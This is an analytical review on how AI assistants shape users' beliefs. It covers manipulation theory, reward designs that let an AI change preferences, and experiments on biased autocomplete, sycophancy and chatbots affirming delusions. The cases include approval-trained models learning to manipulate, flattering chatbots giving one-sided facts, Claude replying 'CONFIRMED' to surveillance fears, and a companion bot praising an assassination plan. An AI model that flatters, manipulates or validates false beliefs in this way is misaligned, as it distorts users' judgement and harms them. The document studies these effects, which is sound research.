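Asking people to declare their use of AI doesn't solve the problem. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people didn't consider themselves the owners of text an AI had written but still avoided publicly naming it as the author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalising the AI's text to them didn't change the effect. These participants knew where the text had come from, so a missing declaration doesn't show that someone has forgotten. Other people may be willing to declare everything but no longer know what to declare. A record kept by the software would help in both cases.

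### Interrupting only when it matters

If an assistant made its user check everything, she would lose most of its benefit. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler looks for something in between, comparing a well-designed AI to a road sign. A driver heading for Edinburgh Castle notices the sign and can disagree with it, but reading it doesn't interrupt her driving.

His best example is a device that Kalnikaitė, Bird and Rogers built to clip onto a supermarket trolley. When a shopper scanned a product, a row of lights showed how far it had travelled, the colour of the lights showed whether it was organic, and a face compared the shopper's choices with other people's. Shoppers said the device slowed them down but didn't disturb their shopping. They scanned more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy. So a small signal can prompt people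 to look further in some cases and not in others. The face depended on the shoppers' choices, though, not on any doubt about the device's own information.

A stronger interruption may suit unfamiliar work. Reicherts and Rogers gave non-experts a data-analysis program with a conversational assistant, played by a hidden human, that prompted them about which kind of chart to use. They concluded that such prompts suit new or open-ended problems, and that an ordinary point-and-click interface is better when users know what they are looking for.

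Designers of AI assistants have two more direct methods. *Cognitive forcing* makes the user think before she can use the AI's answer, for example by asking for her own answer first. If the two answers differ, she has a reason to check. In the bat-and-ball problem, this would help people who work out 5 cents but not those who first answer 10 cents. An *uncertainty display* marks answers the AI is less sure of. Shaw and Nave recommend uncertainty indicators but didn't test them. In their experiments, the AI sounded confident when it was wrong, so an indicator based on how confident it sounded would have failed.

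The researchers did test pay combined with feedback, but it did not halve either the AI's influence or the harm from its errors. It would also be hard to reproduce in daily life, because the feedback came from researchers who already knew the answers. An assistant that could reliably tell its user that her answer was wrong could usually have given her the right one to begin with.

### When a check pays

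Whether to interrupt depends on what a check is worth. It pays when:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and an error that slips through wastes 100 minutes of the user's time. On average, a check saves 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3 minutes. If checking takes 2 minutes, she should check every answer. If the error rate were below about 3.3%, she would do better to check none.

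She can do even better if the AI can flag its doubtful answers. Suppose it flags 10 of every 100 answers, and 32% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%.

| Answers | Error rate | Average saving from a check | Worth 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flagged | 32% | 19.2 minutes | Yes |
| 90 unflagged | 2% | 1.2 minutes | No |

Checking all 100 answers saves 300 minutes and takes 200, for a net gain of 100 minutes. Checking only the flagged ones saves 192 minutes and takes 20, for a net gain of 172, and interrupts the user a tenth as often.

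Flagging uncertain answers only works if the AI's confidence varies with its accuracy from one answer to the next. If an AI is right 95% of the time and says it is 95% sure of every answer, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were correct. They also cite an argument that the usual methods of training and testing reward guessing confidently over admitting ignorance. Newer models' confidence may track their accuracy better, but a designer who relies on flags needs to measure this for the specific model and task.

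Applying the rule also requires facts about the user. A wrong restaurant address wastes ten minutes of her time, and a wrong dose could do far more harm, so the assistant has to estimate what she will do with an answer as well as whether it is right. How many errors she catches depends on her own knowledge. If she loses skill through relying on the AI and catches only 30% of errors, a check saves 1.5 minutes, and under the rule she should stop checking, just when she has become more dependent on the AI.

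Flags are weakest against the problem that worried Wheeler. The assistant left an important remark out of its summary because it hadn't classified the remark as important, so it had no uncertainty to flag. To find errors of this kind, the user has to check some answers that the AI hasn't flagged.

She can do this by picking a few at random. Checking 5 of the 90 unflagged answers takes 10 minutes and saves 6 on average, so it reduces her gain of 172 minutes by 4. It also tests how reliable the flags are. After checking 50 unflagged answers this way, she would expect to have caught fewer than one error if 2% of the unflagged answers were wrong, but about three if 10% were.

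## What manipulation means when the AI helps form the user's beliefs

An assistant can mislead its user with true statements, which checking its output for falsehoods would not catch. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by accurately describing recent plane crashes. Most people would still call this manipulation.

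The extension goal of non-manipulation should rule it out. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and most of their definitions assume that one person is influencing another, whereas there may be no second party if the AI is part of the user's mind.

### Three definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the usual objection that people also manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. A defender of the definition can reply that a parent who notices the nagging can take it into account, and so still makes their own decision.

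Memory and mood also influence people without their noticing. Someone considering a job offer may remember one bad manager and not three good ones, without ever knowing why. A bad mood may make the same offer look worse. People don't usually call this manipulation. If all unnoticed influence were manipulation, an AI that achieved transparency-in-use would be manipulative just because its user had stopped noticing it. The second half of the definition reduces this conflict, because a user who can inspect the tool whenever she likes could easily become aware of its influence.

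Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that gets around reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but not most guilt trips, whose victims may think hard about what to do. If the definition includes every non-rational influence, it would also cover dressing up for an interview and the effects of mood. The definition is especially hard to apply to an AI that helps its user reason, because the AI's influence is part of the reasoning. Before a biopsy, for example, a patient may reason carefully about all four considerations that an assistant chose for her to weigh. Massimo Renzo's account fits this case better, since he holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly.

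In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Telling a traveller plane-crash stories counts as manipulation because it directs their attention and fear at a small risk. Telling an insecure tenant that everyone like her is moving to a certain area also counts. Nagging is harder to fit into this definition. In 2025, Noggle proposed that pressure such as nagging works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake.

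Memory and mood often make people fall short of these ideals, but not intentionally. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred. The account requires an agent who influences someone intentionally, so it correctly implies that memory and mood don't manipulate people, but it leaves open whether an AI does.

### Four features of manipulation by AI

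Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include. They wanted to cover systems that manipulate people even though nobody designed them to. The last column of the table applies each feature to a person's own memory and mood.

| Feature | What it means for an AI | Why it is hard to use | Memory and mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people increases the reward the system gets in training | A system may ignore an incentive, or manipulate without one | No outside party rewards them for changing the person |
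| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure it | None |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | People may be wrong about this, and asking them can suggest the answer | Often high |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the action | Someone has to judge which changes are good | Sometimes serious |

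People don't call memory manipulative, even though it can work covertly and cause harm. The difference seems to be that memory has no intent and no outside incentives. But a definition of manipulation that requires intent would exclude some troubling systems. For example, a program that tries out different screen layouts and keeps whichever produces the most purchases could settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a salesman had chosen them.

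The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle such a program, including dropping the requirement of intent or calling the program's influence only "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether their method reveals any reasons to the other person. This fits a system that selects whatever sells, but a bad mood also influences people without regard to reasons, and it doesn't manipulate them. It seems right to call someone careless only if they could have taken care, and for a simple program that means its designers.

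Banning every incentive to influence people would go too far. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that learns how best to order maths exercises has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless without that incentive.

### Influence without intent

A small model illustrates how an assistant could change its user's mind without intending to. Its numbers don't come from an experiment.

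A woman is wondering whether to leave her job. Her view starts at 0.3 on a scale from 0 (certainly stay) to 1 (certainly leave). The assistant's answers lean towards leaving, at 0.6. In each round of conversation, she moves 20% of the way towards the assistant's view, and the assistant moves 10% of the way towards hers because it personalises its answers.

| Round | User | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
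| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Both settle at 0.5. In general, if the user starts at u and moves by a fraction p each round, and the AI starts at a and moves by a fraction q, then:

final view = (q × u + p × a) / (p + q)

The user ends up at (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.5. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − p − q, which is 0.7 here. The formula works whenever p + q is above 0 and below 1. The user covers p / (p + q), or two thirds, of the original distance. Without personalisation, she would end up at 0.6.

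These rules don't include an aim, so the assistant would behave the same way if it had no preference about her career. Two friends who talk often could converge like this too, so the model doesn't show that the influence is bad. The assistant's 0.6 might reflect good evidence about her industry. Experiments on how far AI shifts people's opinions can test whether 20% is realistic.

In this model, checking fidelity by comparing the AI's view with the user's can be misleading. After ten rounds the two views are almost identical, so the assistant seems to have learned her opinion very well. But she has moved almost 0.2 and the assistant only 0.1, which the comparison can't show without a record of her original view.

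### Preferences that the AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same difficulty for preferences. In the standard mathematical model of a decision problem, an AI's actions move the world from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The paper adds the user's *cognitive state*, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the user scores the AI's actions. Those actions can now change the scoring as well as the world.

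In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob dislikes the theories and scores exposure to them at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. The table gives the totals for exposing him three times, assuming that doing nothing always scores 0.

| Preferences used to judge | Total score | What the AI does |
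|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves Bob alone |
| Current, at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Converts him |
| Final | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Converts him |

Each choice resembles an existing way of training AI. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks roughly follow *current* preferences, because people click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to using *final* preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. This rewards the model for winning them over by any means that works, and models trained for approval have learned to manipulate the people who give it.

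Judging by *initial* preferences can trap people, even though it looks safest in Bob's case. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever changes his mind. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he initially wanted to be one.

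The mathematics can't determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should take priority. If the AI were introducing him to difficult music that he came to love, the numbers could be the same, and many people would favor his later preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also need a baseline, because they say an AI influences someone's preferences when those preferences develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. This comparison makes sense for a recommendation system but is harder to make for a cognitive extension that someone has used for years, much as it is hard to say what Inga would want if she had never had a memory. Removing the AI now wouldn't provide the baseline, because the AI has already shaped the person.

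### Training that removes the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid choosing between preferences. They treat a person's preferences as a *delicate state*, something that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. They don't try to specify good preferences. Instead, they remove the reward an AI would get from changing them. For a film recommender that earns reward when its user enjoys a film, training would work like this:

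1. The designers draw a diagram of what causes what. A recommendation can lead to reward directly, because she likes the film, or by changing her tastes so that she becomes easier to please.
2. They choose a default, such as random recommendations, and estimate how her tastes would have developed under it.
3. They score each recommendation by how much she would have enjoyed the film with *those* tastes.
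4. They train the AI on these scores, so it gains nothing by changing her tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets the 10. In the modified training, the short path earns nothing because the reward is calculated as if the person were still there, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path, because the training removed only its incentive to push them.

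The second test simulated recommendations for ten types of user and ten types of article. By assumption, people became more interested in the topics they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in their preferences but didn't stop it, and it didn't make the recommendations much less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

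Even when the AI has no incentive to change the user, its actions can still change her as a side effect. In the model of the woman and her job, the AI already lacks that incentive because it earns no reward for moving her, yet she still goes from 0.3 to 0.5. To prevent that, a designer would have to change how far the AI's answers lean or how strongly she responds to them.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. That reason applies less to someone who does most of their thinking with one assistant.

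The method also has a drawback for an AI that is supposed to improve its user's beliefs. Suppose an assistant earns reward when a patient makes a better decision because she has learned that her risk is 9%, not 90%. If her beliefs count as delicate, training does not reward the assistant for that improvement. Training could still reward it for a correct calculation, but not for finding an explanation she understands.

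### Support that serves someone else

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett focus on who benefits from an influence rather than how it works. They use *scaffolding* for anything outside a person that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a calendar or a slide rule. Scaffolding is *hostile* when it changes those demands in a way that undermines the user's interests and serves someone else's. A badly designed calendar that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile, because nobody gains from it.

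Their main example is the slot machine. On early mechanical machines, players could watch the reels and form a fair idea of the odds. Later machines chose the result with a random number generator and then moved the reels to match. Suppose each of three reels shows ten symbols, one of which is a jackpot. A player would reasonably estimate the chance of three jackpots at 1 in 1,000. But if the machine draws from 40 hidden positions per reel, and only one of them is a jackpot, the chance is 1 in 64,000. The designers can also assign many losing positions to the spaces beside the jackpot, so that players keep seeing what look like near misses.

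The player's reasoning may be sensible. The slot machine exploits it by doing part of the work. It turns a question about probability into something the player can see, and gives a wrong answer that favours the casino. Timms and Spurrett call such cases *deep* because the outside structure does significant mental work. An assistant that weighs up options for its user does much more of this work than a slot machine.

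Casinos also learned to make their influence less noticeable. In 2005 Harrah's planned to predict each gambler's "pain point", the loss at which they would stop, and to send an employee with vouchers just before they reached it. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine. The intervention worked better when it was easy to ignore, as one would expect from transparency-in-use. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* also applies the idea to feelings, starting with the cigarette.

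The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that hostile scaffolding would be common. Someone could tamper with Otto's notebook, but nobody would profit from printing a false underground map, because they couldn't know who would use it or when. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment, tracks each player and profits from anyone who stays. They add that phones give app makers similar powers. A personal AI assistant can go further by combining the intimacy of Otto's notebook with a casino's data and reach.

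This account also explains why people don't call memory and mood manipulative, since neither serves someone else's interests. It doesn't require anyone to work out the AI's intentions. A sponsor's interest can shape the user's beliefs through ordinary personalisation. If a recruitment firm paid for the assistant to start at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the woman and the assistant would settle at 0.7, and she would lean towards leaving instead of staying.

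However, the definition doesn't cover harmful drift that benefits nobody. It also requires someone to decide what the user's interests are. Timms and Spurrett suggest either arguing for a view of the person's overall interests or asking whether the scaffolding helps with the task at hand. Under the second test, the same assistant could pass when the user is writing a letter and fail when the user is deciding when to stop chatting.

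### Standards for acceptable influence

*Disclosure* would require an assistant to reveal what it is trying to achieve and how. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and describes an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. The paper uses changes in people's beliefs to judge whether the interface helps, which is sensible because knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily stop it. Telling the woman that her assistant leans towards leaving will change where she ends up only if she then moves less than 20% each round. An assistant also can't disclose an influence that neither it nor its developer has recognised.

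The test of *later endorsement* is whether the user approves of the change once it has happened. This seems fair to someone who has grown to love difficult music, since people often can't judge an experience until they have had it. But the influence may have produced the approval. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content.

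*Endorsement on earlier standards* catches this, because the Alice who set the rule would be horrified. But it can also block changes that a person needs. If someone endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when they start using a therapy chatbot, the chatbot would encourage those patterns.

One way to reduce that problem is to separate the user's earlier opinions from her earlier standards for changing them. The correction from 90% to 9% contradicted the patient's opinion but met her standards. The woman considering her job could accept moving to 0.5 because of new facts about pay, but not because she had heard the same opinion ten times. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues suggested asking people directly about such things, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They noted that companies may not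 want to respect the answers, and that some answers may not deserve respect. People may also have no standards for a kind of influence they have never met, and the standards they do have can drift.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes a stricter test that avoids choosing between the earlier and later person. An AI's policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and the same will be true whenever the versions disagree sharply. But doing nothing isn't neutral for a cognitive extension, because an assistant that stops helping takes away part of how its user thinks.

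For an AI that helps form its user's beliefs, the most defensible test combines two of these standards. The AI should change her mind in a way that meets standards she already held, and she should still approve of the result after learning how it came about. Alice's assistant fails the first part, and an assistant that keeps Derek writing poetry fails the second. An influence strong enough to corrupt both the user's standards and her later judgement could still pass, so it also helps to ask who benefits. If a fast-food chain had paid for the reassurance, the assistant would be hostile scaffolding for the task Alice set it, even if she ended up content. If nobody had paid, its developer might still gain from her satisfaction, and we would have to decide how much weight to give her own view that she had gained too.

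## How much AI assistance shifts users' beliefs in experiments and in real use

In the model of the woman deciding whether to leave her job, each round of conversation moved her a fifth of the way towards her assistant's view. Researchers have measured shifts like this in people using real AI systems. Some of these systems finish a sentence while the person is still writing it, which puts the AI very close to the act of thinking. Others give an answer after the person has made up their mind, or talk through a problem with them. Most of the experiments can show that an AI influenced people, but whether it manipulated them also depends on how the influence worked and, on some definitions, whether anyone intended it.

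### Suggestions that finish the sentence

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

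People with the assistant still did most of the writing, composing 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and taking only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey after the task, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the survey came in the same session, so it doesn't show whether they lasted.

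The same software moved people in opposite directions depending on a setting that the researchers assigned at random, so the shifts followed the setting rather than the evidence. The posts also leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas someone who is gradually persuaded should move towards it as they write. Still, some suggestions probably made points the writers hadn't considered, and good arguments can change people's minds without manipulating them.

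Jakesch and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have interrupted people's thinking and led them to spend time on its argument. *Reactive Writers* (2026) similarly describes people evaluating and elaborating on the AI's ideas instead of searching their memories for their own. The assistant then does part of what memory used to do, as Otto's notebook does, except that Otto wrote the notebook's entries himself.

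Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose view it supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether warnings help. The 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, and their attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Unsung's blog post *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, quoting an account of the study, adds that this included people who used none of the suggested text. Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards significantly reduced the shift, although the researchers had based both on messages in real AI products. This counts against disclosure as a standard for acceptable influence, since a general warning doesn't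 tell a writer which of her thoughts to discount.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. For someone who started at the midpoint, that would be a quarter of the distance to the end the assistant argued for. The model's 20% is therefore plausible for a whole writing session, but it may be too high for each round of a long conversation.

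Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that this is "the subtlest of manipulations" (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The influence in the studies fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. It also fits definitions that require intent, because the researchers chose the slant deliberately. A product with an accidental slant would fit only the hidden-influence definition.

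### Learning an AI's bias

Even an AI that answers after its user has reached her own judgement can affect her next one. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "sad" half the time, and the first 50 participants said "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers then classified 65% of new sets of faces as sad.

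The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces barely predict a person's answer, the best guess is the more common answer. In an extreme test, a network trained on random answers, 53% of them "sad", classified every face as sad. A network trained on almost entirely accurate answers with the same slight bias toward "sad" reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

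A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network as a partner. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Working alone, they had said "sad" about 50% of the time. In the last of six blocks of trials with the network, 61% of their first answers were "sad", about three quarters of the way to the network's own rate. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and weren't just agreeing with its answers.

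Three other groups of 50 had partners that differed in who really gave the answers, or in who participants thought was giving them.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers of "sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
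| Other people | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments had no human adviser for comparison, but these results suggest that people defer more to an AI than to a person, at least on snap judgements about faces. Labelling a partner as an AI was enough to make participants defer at least about twice as often. The human partners were also less biased than the network, so participants had less bias to learn from them.

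Glickman and Sharot's experiment tested only one pass through what they call a feedback loop. They didn't retrain the network on the newly biased answers, and the people it influenced weren't the people who had supplied its training data. An assistant that adapts to one user would be a stronger test of what happens in a coupled system, because it could influence that user and then learn from their changed answers.

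Accurate algorithms improved people's judgement in much the same way. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points led them to overestimate by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People couldn't tell how much bias they were picking up. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that AI suggestions could also strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotyping, depending on which way the suggestions leaned.

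These experiments measure influence that is hard to call manipulation, because the network had no aim of changing anyone and it can be reasonable to learn from a partner that seems better at the task. Glickman and Sharot left open how long the learned bias lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested people on a simulated medical diagnosis task after taking the AI away, and found that they kept making its errors. The person without the AI, A[∅] in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, may therefore lack its help and still make its mistakes.

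### Flattering assistants

A flattering AI pushes its user further towards what she already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. This figure measures agreement and doesn't show whether the agreement changes anyone.

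Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight turns. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-flattering one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, where flattery raised people's ratings of being in the right by 62% and 43% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%.

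Everyone in the live experiment talked to one AI or the other, so some of the difference may come from the non-flattering AI talking people out of their positions. The participants also reported their intentions straight after the chat, which doesn't show whether they later apologised. Telling people that a reply came from a person instead of an AI did not significantly change its effect, unlike in the faces experiment, perhaps because people think AI is especially good at counting sad faces but not at judging quarrels.

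In an exploratory analysis, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. This resembles manipulation as Noggle describes it, in which the manipulator draws attention away from what matters most.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found something similar in three experiments with 3,285 people discussing political topics. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The flattering chatbots changed attitudes mainly by presenting facts one-sidedly, while their praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. People considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Of all the experiments discussed here, these come closest to showing manipulation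 without intent, because the chatbots distorted people's view of the evidence and people didn't notice.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that, in a task where people had to discover a hidden rule, an ordinary chatbot raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, AI advice on average moved people away from the choice they first leaned towards. The experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, and the AI flattered people and offered more considerations on their side than on the other. Most of the experts surveyed predicted the result wrongly. One possible reason for it is that people already know the arguments for their own view, so they learn more about the opposing one even from a lopsided list. A more flattering version of the AI did raise people's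 confidence in their first leanings. The effect of flattery on belief therefore seems to depend on how much the AI still presents of the other side.

All of these are short experiments. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal topics every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had no such discussions. People with the flattering AI were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one.

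Users' relationships with other people changed more than their certainty. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. If this continues over months, the main danger of flattery may be that users go less often to people who would disagree with them. The researchers took these measurements while people were still using the AI, so the study doesn't show whether the effects fade after people stop. The AI also kept no memory between conversations, so an assistant that remembers its user could have different effects.

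People often prefer a flattering AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They more often said they chose it because it understood them and was easy to talk to than because its advice was objective. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers more highly. This approval doesn't meet the stronger form of the test of later endorsement, because these people hadn't learned how the AI was influencing them.

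### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

In experiments, researchers assign people an AI and a topic, but in real use people choose both. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and summarized them for the researchers.

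The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Most transcripts can't reveal this directly, so the study measures the *potential* for it. A small model first set aside conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

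- **Reality distortion:** the AI could lead the user to false beliefs. A severe case is one where it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI. In a severe case, they do so systematically.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, in severe cases across many parts of life.

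Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The rate doesn't show how many users are affected. Someone who has five conversations a day would average about 1.4 such cases a year if they were spread randomly across conversations, but they probably cluster among few people.

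Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software. In the reality distortion cases, the AI mostly validated what users already believed and seldom invented falsehoods. Users then came back with larger claims. Some users, for example, sought confirmation of surveillance plots, and the AI replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

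These figures are estimates. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean rating a moderate case as severe. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show what users would have believed without Claude. It mostly measures agreement and delegation that could influence people.

In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, for instance telling the AI that it had opened their eyes. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that seemed not to fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. One phrase from these cases, "it wasn't me", is almost a definition of failed fidelity, since the words went out under the user's name but the user didn't recognise them as their own. Because the researchers saw each conversation separately,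 they couldn't tell how long a belief lasted or whether regret came later.

User ratings didn't reliably reveal the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on the AI's words or judgements in ways that didn't fit their values, often with signs of regret. People can notice that a message doesn't sound like them, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it.

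### Delusions shared with a chatbot

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler addresses the most extreme cases, describing two ways a delusion can be distributed across a person and an AI. In the first, the AI introduces the error. If Otto relied on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York, it might list a museum that doesn't exist, perhaps with a generated photograph of him there, and he could then "remember" a visit he never made. In the second, the person supplies the false belief, and the AI affirms and helps develop it.

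Her main example of the second kind is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing his plan with a companion chatbot called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it called the plan "very wise". Osler argues that Sarai helped Chail to think through and record his plan, as a notebook might, but also gave him social confirmation that a notebook can't, because it responded like another person who shared his view of reality.

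Osler points out that people with delusions often don't act on them, and suggests, while calling it speculative, that Sarai's confirmation may have helped turn Chail's belief into action. Chail was judged to be suffering from psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. Eugene Torres, another of her cases, had no history of mental illness before he talked with ChatGPT about whether the world is a simulation, and those conversations drew him into paranoia. That makes a pre-existing illness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect.

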